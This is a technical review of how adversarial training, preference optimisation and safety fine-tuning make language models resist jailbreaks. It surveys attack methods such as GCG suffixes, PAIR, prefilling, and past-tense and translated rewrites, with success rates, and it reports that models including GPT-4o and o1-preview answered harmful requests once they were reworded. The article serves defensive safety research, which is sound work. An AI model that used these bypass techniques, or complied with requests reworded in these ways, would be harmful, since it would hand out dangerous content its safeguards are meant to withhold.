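# Adversarial training combined with preference optimisation and safety fine-tuning in large language models

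## Jailbreaks, safety fine-tuning and adversarial training

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting, over and over, what comes next. Companies that release such models as assistants train them to turn down certain requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. This training, safety fine-tuning, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or to answer them safely. It works fairly well when people ask plainly. It works much worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts that someone has built to make a model produce the content it learned to refuse. (Prompt injection is a neighbouring problem: text, often hidden in a document or web page, makes a model follow instructions against those of its developer or user.)

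Ordinary safety fine-tuning uses a fixed list of harmful requests. Adversarial training adds a search, repeated during training, for inputs on which the current model fails, and trains the model to behave safely on them. The method comes from image recognition and needed substantial changes to suit text.

### Tokens, embeddings and the probability of an answer

In *Large Language Models* (2026), Türkoğlu defines a token as a word or part of a word. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores an embedding for each one, which is a long list of numbers that represents the token. A prompt of n tokens becomes n lists of numbers, and the network computes everything else from those. An attacker can change these numbers by any amount, however small, but can't make equally small changes to the words, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "bank" to "river".

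Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken with the prompt and the earlier part of the answer in view:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i} P_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and θ the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Since long answers have very small probabilities, researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm, −log P, which is zero when the model assigns the desired answer probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

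Training calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly (the gradient), then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker who has the weights can keep them fixed and run the same calculation on the input, so attack and defence both use gradients.

On this description, whether a model refuses depends on how probable a refusal is after a given prompt. A different prompt can change the probabilities, and nothing guarantees that a refusal will remain more probable than other answers.

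### The stages of training, and where safety data enters

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo models, so they show the usual order of training more clearly than most models do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that is first pretrained to predict the next token across up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter stages follow, one weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had little practice as an assistant.

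Three further stages turn the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce good answers to sample requests, with −log P of the good answer as the loss. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both probabilities are measured against those of a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The most common version is direct preference optimisation (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For Olmo 3, the scorers are automatic checkers for mathematics, code and instruction following, and another language model for chat. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model trained to predict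 which answers people prefer.

These later stages, which include any adversarial training, take much less time and computation than pretraining. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took roughly 56 days on a large cluster, with about 47 spent on the base model and 9 on everything after it. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, the later stages used under 2% as much computation as pretraining. Türkoğlu cites 4.9 units for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining the underlying GPT-3.

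Safety examples can enter at any stage, and recipes differ a lot. Roughly 12% of the prompts in the supervised data for OLMo 2, the previous generation, were safety prompts (about 111,000 of some 939,000), based on figures in *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that no source in the preference data for the smallest OLMo 2 model carries a safety label, though some pairs reuse safety prompts from the supervised stage.

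The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) lists safety as one of three explicit aims of preference optimisation. It reports that the model assigned low probability to refusals written by people, and that training it to produce them inflated its refusal rate and damaged other abilities. Refusals that the model had written itself caused neither problem. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes safety training in the last stage, using reinforcement learning on harmful prompts, some plain and some already in jailbreak form.

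In the open models, most of the safety gain usually comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on the same harmful requests. On the SORRY-Bench set of requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and the Instruct version did so 3.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose again after DPO and was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports the same jump in safety at instruction tuning in multilingual tests, but finds that over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests, also rises at this stage.

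Less evidence is available on closed models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that two pretrained Gemini models given only supervised fine-tuning were remarkably similar to the production versions on safety tests. The paper limits its claim to Gemini, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of pretraining.

Pretraining may well contribute something. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models whose pretraining ended with safety-related text kept more of their refusals through DPO than models whose pretraining ended with ordinary web text. The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. The safety score of Olmo 3 Think 32B barely changed between supervised fine-tuning and DPO (64.8 to 65.3), then reached 83.6 after a long run of reinforcement learning whose data had no safety category. However, some of the chat prompts in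 that run came from a collection that includes safety examples, so the cause is hard to determine.

### Kinds of attack

The low rates above come from fixed lists of requests. Nobody had searched for wordings that this particular model would fall for. Attack algorithms do exactly that, and a handful of them recur throughout the literature on defences:

- GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) appends a suffix of tokens to the request and uses the model's gradients to optimise it.
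- PAIR has a second language model write a prompt, look at the reply and refine the prompt.
- TAP works like PAIR but explores several lines of refinement at once, as a tree.
- PAP paraphrases the request using a stock of persuasive strategies.
- AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them with a genetic algorithm.
- Best-of-N tries many random variations of one prompt until one of them gets through.

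All six attacks are discrete, meaning they change words or tokens and produce text that a user could type. A continuous attack changes the embeddings directly, and the result need not match any real text. It is therefore of little use against a model behind a chat window, but its speed makes it attractive for use during training. A latent attack directly changes the activations of the hidden layers, which are the intermediate numbers between input and output.

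The standard measure of all this is the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, define it for a behaviour b, an attack that produces N prompts and a model f as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, b\big)$$

where f(x_i) is the model's reply to the i-th prompt and c is a judge that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Averaged over many behaviours, with one prompt each, this is simply the share of harmful requests on which the attack obtains a harmful answer.

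An attack's measured success rate depends more on how replies are judged than on the formula used to calculate it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed the practice of counting an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", from a set list, so a nonsensical reply could count as a jailbreak. When Mazeika and colleagues compared judges with human labels, phrase matching agreed about 70% of the time and their own trained classifier about 93%.

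A single attack success rate also describes only one attack, while real attackers can try several. The worst-case attack success rate is the share of requests for which at least one attack in a set succeeds. *MIXAT* (2025) reports both kinds of rate for Meta's Llama3-8B, which had safety fine-tuning but no adversarial training. The model answered 25% of 40 harmful requests when asked directly. Individual attacks succeeded on between 22.5% and 82.5% of the requests, and the worst-case rate was 90%.

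### The min-max problem, for images and then for text

The mathematical form of adversarial training dates from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their subject was the image classifier, a network that gives each picture a label. Changes to the pixels too slight for a person to notice can make such a network call a cat something else. Mądry and colleagues wrote the defence as

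$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Given a picture x with its correct label y, the attacker chooses the change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible, leaving the classifier most wrong. The change must come from the perturbation set S, which in the experiments allowed every pixel to shift by up to a small fixed amount. The outer part then adjusts the weights θ to make that worst loss small, on average over the training data (the symbol 𝔼).

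In practice the two parts alternate. For each batch of pictures, the attack changes each picture in several small steps in the direction that increases the loss, moving it back into S whenever a step takes it outside. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered pictures with their original labels.

The formula is attractive because a small worst-case loss over S guarantees that no permitted change fools the network. But this guarantee requires finding the worst change, which the search could in principle miss. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around individual pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the search doesn't miss a much worse change. Under the strongest attacks tested, their trained networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on a harder set of small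 colour photographs.

Neither the set S nor the model's goal in this scheme carries over directly to text. For a picture, S contains only changes that preserve the correct label, and the classifier must give the same answer across all of them. A jailbreak can be any prompt, however different from the original request, and the model must avoid the harmful output no matter which prompt the attacker uses. Mazeika and colleagues describe the difference as one between making a network smoother and restricting its possible outputs.

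The other trouble is that a language model has no single correct label for the attacker to push away from. Lower the probability of "cat", and whatever replaces it is a mistake. Lower the probability of one refusal, and the model may just refuse in other words, or produce gibberish. So attacks on language models usually aim at something specific: a harmful answer chosen beforehand, often only its compliant opening. Write y_h for that answer and T(x) for the perturbation set around the harmful request x. The attacker looks for

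$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x' \in T(x)} \; \log P_\theta(y_h \mid x')$$

that is, the permitted version of the request after which the harmful answer is most probable. T(x) can be the request with any suffix of a given length, or its paraphrases, or its embeddings shifted by at most some distance, and the formula stays the same. The difficulty does not. With suffixes, the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, while shifted embeddings permit the same kind of gradient steps as pixels.

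In adversarial training for image models, the attacker tries to maximise the same loss that the defender minimises. Strictly speaking, the language-model version is no longer a min-max problem, because the two objectives differ. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that the attacker makes a particular harmful answer more likely, instead of making the safe answer as unlikely as possible, while the defender minimises a different quantity. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) brings the objectives closer together with an attack that both makes the harmful answer more likely and makes the safe answer less likely. Most researchers still call all of these methods adversarial training, which is harmless as long as nobody assumes that the guarantee from the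 min-max version still applies.

### The toward, away and retain losses

What the defender minimises has three parts. The form below is the one that Mazeika and colleagues used for R2D2, their method of training against GCG suffixes:

$$L_{\text{toward}} = -\log P_\theta(y_s \mid \hat{x})$$

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - P_\theta(y_h \mid \hat{x})\big)$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = -\log P_\theta(y \mid x) \quad \text{on ordinary requests}$$

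Here y_s is a safe answer, in this case a fixed refusal, and training minimises the sum of the three.

Suppose the harmful request is for bomb-making instructions. The model refuses the plain request, but the attack has found a version x̂ after which the refusal has a probability of only 0.05 and the compliant answer 0.6 (the numbers are invented). The toward loss is then about 3.0 and the away loss about 0.9. Training lowers the toward loss by making the refusal more likely after x̂, and the away loss by making the compliant answer less likely. If a few updates raise the probability of the refusal to 0.7 and reduce that of the compliant answer to 0.02, the losses fall to about 0.36 and 0.02. The attack then has to find a new x̂ against the updated model, and the cycle repeats.

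If the attacker may not change anything, x̂ equals x, and the toward loss becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning on refusals. This form of adversarial training is therefore safety fine-tuning preceded by a search for x̂. Together, the toward and away losses resemble a preference pair, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the compliant answer as the rejected one, and later methods use this similarity.

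Either of these two losses would be weak alone. Making one harmful answer improbable leaves countless others possible, so the toward loss gives the model a specific response to give instead. But the toward loss has no term for the harmful answer.

Xhonneux and colleagues use a second form of the away loss, in which they minimise log P(y_h | x̂) itself. When the harmful answer has a probability of 0.5, both forms push its log-probability down equally hard. At 0.001, the push from R2D2's form has shrunk to about a thousandth of that, whereas the plain logarithm pushes as hard as before and would continue to do so even after the harmful answer had become practically impossible. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore add a cut-off beyond which the loss is almost flat. They also tried R2D2's form with their own continuous attacks and could not get a model that was both robust and useful, but they do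 not explain why.

The retain loss, which several papers call the utility loss, is computed on a separate set of ordinary, unattacked requests with helpful answers, not on the bomb request. It keeps those answers probable. Without it, a model could bring both the toward loss and the away loss near zero by giving the fixed refusal to every prompt, which would make it useless as an assistant.

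## What safety fine-tuning leaves open and what adversarial training adds

Safety fine-tuning lowers the chance of a harmful answer to a typical request, but attackers don't send typical requests. The refusals it teaches often depend on the first few tokens of the answer, and many fail when someone rewords the request. The usual argument for adding an attack search is that training must therefore include prompts on which the current model fails, and finding those takes a search. The evidence for these weaknesses is good, but the argument's conclusion is harder to defend, because better data or a different style of safety training might close the same gaps without a search.

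### Average risk and worst-case risk

Let h(x) be the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to the prompt x. Ordinary safety fine-tuning lowers the average of h over some collection D of harmful requests. An attacker who can reword each request cares about a different quantity:

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[h(x)], \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in T(x)} h(x')\Big]$$

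T(x) is again the perturbation set, here all the wordings the attacker can use. Suppose a request has 1,000 plausible wordings, and the model always answers five of them harmfully and refuses the rest (the numbers are invented). Someone who picks a wording at random gets a harmful answer 0.5% of the time, but someone who knows one of the five gets one every time. More safety data might reduce the five to two, which would lower the average risk from 0.5% to 0.2% but leave the worst case unchanged.

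A low rate of harmful answers to plain requests can greatly understate the risk. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, gave 100 harmful requests to four open models set to always choose the most probable next token, and none produced a harmful answer. They then followed the other likely continuations and added up the probability of the harmful ones. The total was 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for a Mistral model. Even at 0.4%, an attacker who collects 100 independent answers to a request will get at least one harmful answer about a third of the time.

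Next they wrapped the requests in 18 known jailbreak templates. On three of the four models, every request produced a harmful answer with at least one template. Sampling 100 answers per template, or up to 1,800 per request, favoured the attacker, but a script can easily make that many attempts. The templates also changed the ranking of the models. Under the most effective ones, the probability of a harmful answer was about 0.91 for the Qwen models and 0.78 for the Mistral model, which had appeared by far the riskiest on plain requests.

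### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied where in an answer safety training has its effect. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's safety-trained assistant, opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the answers from its base model, which had no safety training, to be harmful. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Pretraining has taught the model that detailed help rarely follows such an apology in ordinary text. Safety training can therefore appear to work just by making the model likely to open with one.

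To find out whether real training takes this shortcut, they compared each safety-trained model with its base model along the text of harmful answers. At token k they measured

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the safety-trained model and the base model is zero when both give the same probabilities for the next token, and it grows as those probabilities move apart. For both Llama and Gemma, it was high over the first few tokens and much lower after them. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

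They attribute this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't begin them with part of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, and once nearly all of those open with a refusal, training hardly ever penalises what would follow a harmful opening. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can push a harmful answer's probability to zero by lowering only that of the first token. The away loss has the same weakness because it penalises the probability of the whole harmful answer. Adding an attack to the training therefore does not by itself make refusals hold beyond the first few tokens.

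Prefilling exploits this weakness directly. The attacker writes the start of the model's answer, which anyone with the weights can do. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time after five harmful tokens and 57.0% of the time after forty. The weakness also helps explain why GCG can succeed by optimising only for a compliant opening.

Qi and colleagues then tried to deepen the refusals. They took 256 harmful instructions with harmful answers, cut each answer off at a random point within its first 100 tokens, and trained the model to refuse from there. Half of the time they left out the harmful start, and they mixed in ordinary requests to preserve usefulness. After this training, prefilling succeeded 2.8% to 4.5% of the time. GCG's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another, while the model's win rate on a test of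 general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training involved no attack search, so the prefilling result favours better data as the remedy. The GCG result fits that view less well, because an optimised attack still succeeded nearly one time in five.

### Changing the tense or the language

Safety fine-tuning can fail even without an optimised attack. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried up to 20 rewrites of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them drew a harmful answer.

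| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 as judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 as judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 70B as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% |

On GPT-4o, a single past-tense rewrite bypassed refusal for 57% of the requests. GCG suffixes built against a different model worked on only 1%, so the model resisted a well-known kind of attack but not a change of tense. Future-tense rewrites did less well, at 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as more innocent, or that refusal data contains more requests about hypothetical or future acts. The gap between the two judges makes the exact figures less certain, since a general answer to a historical question is hard to classify.

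R2D2's results suggest that adversarial training does not necessarily protect a model against past-tense rewrites. R2D2 was trained against GCG suffixes optimised on the model itself, yet its attack success rate under these rewrites was the highest in the table with GPT-4 as judge and second only to GPT-4o's with Llama-3 as judge.

Translation produced a similar failure a year earlier. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages, translated GPT-4's replies back into English and labelled them by hand. Fewer than 1% of the English originals succeeded. In four languages with little training data, between 16% and 53% of requests succeeded, depending on the language, and 79% succeeded in at least one of the four. The corresponding figure for four widely used languages was 11%. Many of the failed attempts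 in the rarer languages failed because GPT-4 misunderstood the request, not because it refused. For two of the four, about two thirds of the replies were too unclear to classify. The model is long out of date, and the results mainly illustrate how a model can understand a language well enough to answer harmful requests in it without reliably refusing them.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, offer an account of why adversarial training misses such prompts. What a developer wants to lower is the worst-case loss averaged over all the harmful requests that people might plausibly write. What training lowers is the same loss averaged over a finite dataset:

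$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L(x+\delta,\, y)\Big], \qquad R_{\text{emp}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L(x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here q stands for natural language as a whole and D for the dataset. Training can fail because the search misses the worst change δ to a given prompt, or because D contains nothing like the prompt an attacker will send. Most research on adversarial training has worked on the search. But a search that can only add a suffix to a present-tense English request will never produce its past-tense form or its Zulu translation. The R2D2 figures fit this account well for tense, but the evidence for translation is weaker because Yong and colleagues tested only GPT-4.

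### Whether better data would be enough

If past-tense requests are missing from the data, a developer can add them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary conversations and 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 harmful requests, each rewrite paired with a refusal. They tested it on 50 other requests. When refusals made up 2% of the mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal, measured on borderline but harmless requests, rose from 3% to 6%. With 5% refusals, the attack's success rate fell to 0%, but over-refusal rose to 22%. With 30% refusals, over-refusal reached 61%.

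So a known weakness is easy to fix, if done with care, but someone had to think of trying the past tense first. An attack search can find failures that nobody has identified, but only within its perturbation set, and R2D2's set did not include past-tense rewording.

Data and training schedules can also make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, across three models, staged preference optimisation suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO. The suppression was still 2.7 times as strong between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer, where shallow training has usually lost its effect. The models also resisted prefilling better.

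The most striking recent result for this side comes from a study of automated alignment researchers at Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten separate problems, one of which was jailbreaks. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single H200 GPU, looked at the scores and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. For jailbreaks the target was Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, and the score on each benchmark b was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

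$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean across benchmarks covering adversarial suffixes, role-play personas and rewritten requests, so a method that helped against two of these but did nothing for the third would score zero. The best of 152 methods closed 67% of the gap. It also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw and on a larger model.

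For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop ideas, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. Seven of the 30 ideas concerned jailbreaks, and the best closed 10% of the gap. The agents passed that mark after 14.5 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not see a score and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the maximum of many noisy measurements. The comparison mostly shows the value of repeated trials when each one takes half an hour.

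On jailbreaks, the agents combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the internal direction in the network associated with refusal, and they moved towards preference optimisation partway through. Across all ten problems, 63% of the methods had a term or data mix that preserved ordinary behaviour, 19% had a term that made unwanted tokens less likely, and 41% put training prompts in attack-like wrappers. These techniques closely resemble the retain and away losses. The study's breakdown of methods has no category for a search against the current model, so 67% may be roughly what half an hour of well-chosen data and losses can achieve without such a search.

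Two features of the test make that figure look better than it might under attack. First, the benchmarks include jailbreaks that other people had already produced, not new ones optimised against the retrained model. The closest test to a new attack was an audit in which another model generated its own adversarial framings, and the selected methods generally did better than the baseline there. Second, the checks for side effects in the jailbreak run covered knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, but not over-refusal. Chen and colleagues added an over-refusal check in a later experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, where it was a factor in 69 of 73 rejections. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also automates safety fine-tuning. It reduced one family of jailbreaks, again by more than baselines that did not adapt.

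The most direct way to test what adversarial training adds is to keep the data fixed and turn the attack off, as Xhonneux and colleagues did for CAPO, their preference-optimisation variant. In a related test, Hu and colleagues found that training on varied, generated prompts alone left a model highly vulnerable to Best-of-N attacks. Some GCG attacks also succeeded despite Qi and colleagues' deeper refusals. These last two results suggest that good data can address failures people can describe, but isn't enough against optimised attacks.

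### Reasoning about written policies

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced for its reasoning models, trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. A model that applies the policy should, in principle, handle requests worded in ways that its training never included.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) describe the procedure for deliberative alignment in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. Each training prompt, harmful or harmless, has a category label, and each category has a policy. A strong reasoning model receives the prompt with the relevant policy and writes its reasoning and an answer. A reward model filters the results. The developer then removes the policy text from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the target model on them, so that it has to reproduce the policy reasoning without seeing the policy. Reinforcement learning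 often follows.

Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to six small open models, using several larger models as teachers. The small models picked up the style of reasoning but still gave unsafe answers to some jailbreaks. When they drew eight answers to each prompt, many of the prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half of the time. The unsafe answers also stayed closer to what the model would have written before the training. They then picked, from each set of eight, the answer whose internal representation was least like the original model's. This cut attack success by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark, and it also reduced attack success after reinforcement learning. Policy reasoning had evidently made the models able to give safe answers, but not reliably, which again shows the gap between average and worst-case risk. However,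 small models imitating larger ones are a weak test of the method, and a frontier model trained on its own reasoning could do much better.

OpenAI included its usage policies in the reasoning training of o1-preview, the 2024 model listed in the table above. Rewriting requests in the past tense still raised the attack success rate from 2% to 78%. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the visible summary of the reasoning often included a warning that the request might be harmful, but the model then answered because the question was historical. Many of these answers were vaguer and less useful to an attacker than those of earlier models, a difference that yes-or-no scoring does not capture. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether safety reasoning holds up across varied and adversarial settings.

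A developer can combine policy reasoning with an attack search by running the search against a model that reasons about policies, then training the model on the cases where its reasoning goes wrong.

### Where the attack enters training

Most simply, adversarial training can be a separate stage after alignment. Hu and colleagues start from finished assistants, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and minimise

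$$\log P_\theta(y_h \mid \hat{x}) - \log P_\theta(y_s \mid \hat{x}) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first two terms are the away and toward losses on the attacked request x̂. The last term replaces the retain loss. On ordinary requests x, it penalises the model for drifting from θ₀, its weights before this stage, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This method suits outside researchers because it needs only the released model and a modest amount of data, but it patches habits the model already has. Qi and colleagues used it because Meta had not published Llama 2's alignment data, and they describe the result as inherently suboptimal compared with building in deep alignment from the start.

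With a joint loss, the developer adds the adversarial term to the alignment objective itself:

$$L = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}$$

L_align might be the supervised or the preference loss from ordinary post-training. The ordinary examples then teach the model to be helpful, whereas in a separate adversarial training stage they only preserve what it has already learned. Helpfulness and resistance to attacks develop together, so neither has to be recovered afterwards. But the developer must have the full alignment data and must run attacks throughout a longer training process, while the model is still changing quickly.

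Attacks can also supply prompts for reinforcement learning. The attacker searches for a prompt that works on the current model, and the scorer rates the reply for safety. No one has to choose a harmful answer y_h or a fixed refusal in advance, so the model can learn any safe reply that scores well. This also addresses the cause of shallowness that Qi and colleagues identified. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model seldom departs from its standard refusal, but a successful attack makes it do so, and the scorer can then penalise the reply. GPT-Red, discussed later, involves an attacker that learns. Reinforcement learning takes considerable compute. Only 2 of the 1,601 methods in the study by Chen and colleagues used it, which they attribute to the limit of one GPU and half an hour.

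### Whether later fine-tuning undoes the hardening

Businesses often fine-tune a released model on their own harmless data, which can accidentally make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three ordinary datasets, then sent it plain harmful requests. They repeated both steps with a version they had trained to refuse partway through a harmful answer.

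| Later training data | Original model | Model with deeper refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | not reported |
| Dialogue summaries (SAMSum) | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 0.9% |

Most of the damage came early, with the original model's rate reaching 22.1% after ten training steps on the dialogue summaries. Answers in the new data didn't start with the assistant's usual friendly opening, so training made large updates to the first few tokens, which the refusals also depended on. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps lowered the original model's rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, so abrupt training caused part of the problem. Gemma's rate stayed below 3% on all three datasets.

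Qi and colleagues also tried a fine-tuning loss that strongly resists changes to the first five tokens and only weakly resists later ones. Used on the original model with the same gradual start, it held the rate after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning is much harder to resist. Training on a hundred harmful examples raised the rate to 88.9% in the original model and 55.2% in the deepened one. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) finds that defences built specifically against such malicious fine-tuning erode as training continues.

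None of this measures how well adversarial training holds up under later fine-tuning. The deepened model's resistance came from its training data, and the requests sent after fine-tuning were plain ones, so it is still unknown whether its added protection against GCG survived. A direct test would take a model hardened by an attack search, fine-tune it on harmless data and run the attacks again. A non-exhaustive search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such test. Chen and colleagues name a similar gap in their own work, since they did not test whether their improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Until someone runs these tests, a developer who hardens a model and then trains it further has good reason to repeat the attacks at the end.

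## The cost of finding attacks during training

Adversarial training repeats its attack search as the model changes, so the speed of the search largely determines how much adversarial training a developer can do. Searching over text is slow. In R2D2, which trains a model against GCG suffixes, the search uses about 99% of the computation, and several later methods were designed mainly to avoid that computation.

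### What efficiency means

Researchers call a method efficient when its attacks are cheap, when the whole training run is cheap, or when it buys a lot of robustness for the money. These can come apart. The cost of a run is roughly

$$C_{\text{run}} = T\,(n\,C_{\text{attack}} + C_{\text{loss}})$$

where T is the number of weight updates, n the number of attacked examples in each update, C_attack the computation needed to attack one example, and C_loss the cost of training on the batch once the attacks are ready. A method with cheap attacks can still be expensive if it needs a great many of them. And a cheap run is worth little if the model stays easy to break, so the most useful figure is the robustness gained per unit of computation, for example the fall in the worst-case attack success rate divided by C_run.

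Robustness can also be measured by how much computation an attack needs. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, point out that the usual success rate gives the same score to a model that complies at once and one that complies on the tenth attempt. They counted the arithmetic operations each attack used, including those of any helper model, and recorded the average per request by the time half of the requests had succeeded. The figures below, in trillions of operations, are for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, an open model with a published version for each stage of training. The template attack wraps the request in ready-made jailbreak framings.

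| Training stage | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| DPO | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning gave the most protection, and the later stages lost some of it, much as in Olmo 3. The table also shows why a defence against one attack may be worth little. An attacker can choose the cheapest attack in the row, so making GCG ten times as expensive would not help a model that templates already break for a twelfth of the price. (Each attack had at most ten steps, far fewer than GCG normally uses.)

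### Why searching over text is slow

Ten small gradient steps are usually enough for an attack on pixels or embeddings, but text is made of discrete tokens and can't be changed in small steps. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows more than 10^89 suffixes of 20 tokens. The gradient is unreliable for searching them because it predicts the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large change.

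GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates. At each step, it runs the model on 512 candidate suffixes, each differing from the current one by a single token, and keeps the best. Each step takes 513 forward passes, in which the model processes a text once, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. A full attack of 500 steps takes about 257,000 passes. Mazeika and colleagues put the time at 20 minutes per attack for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

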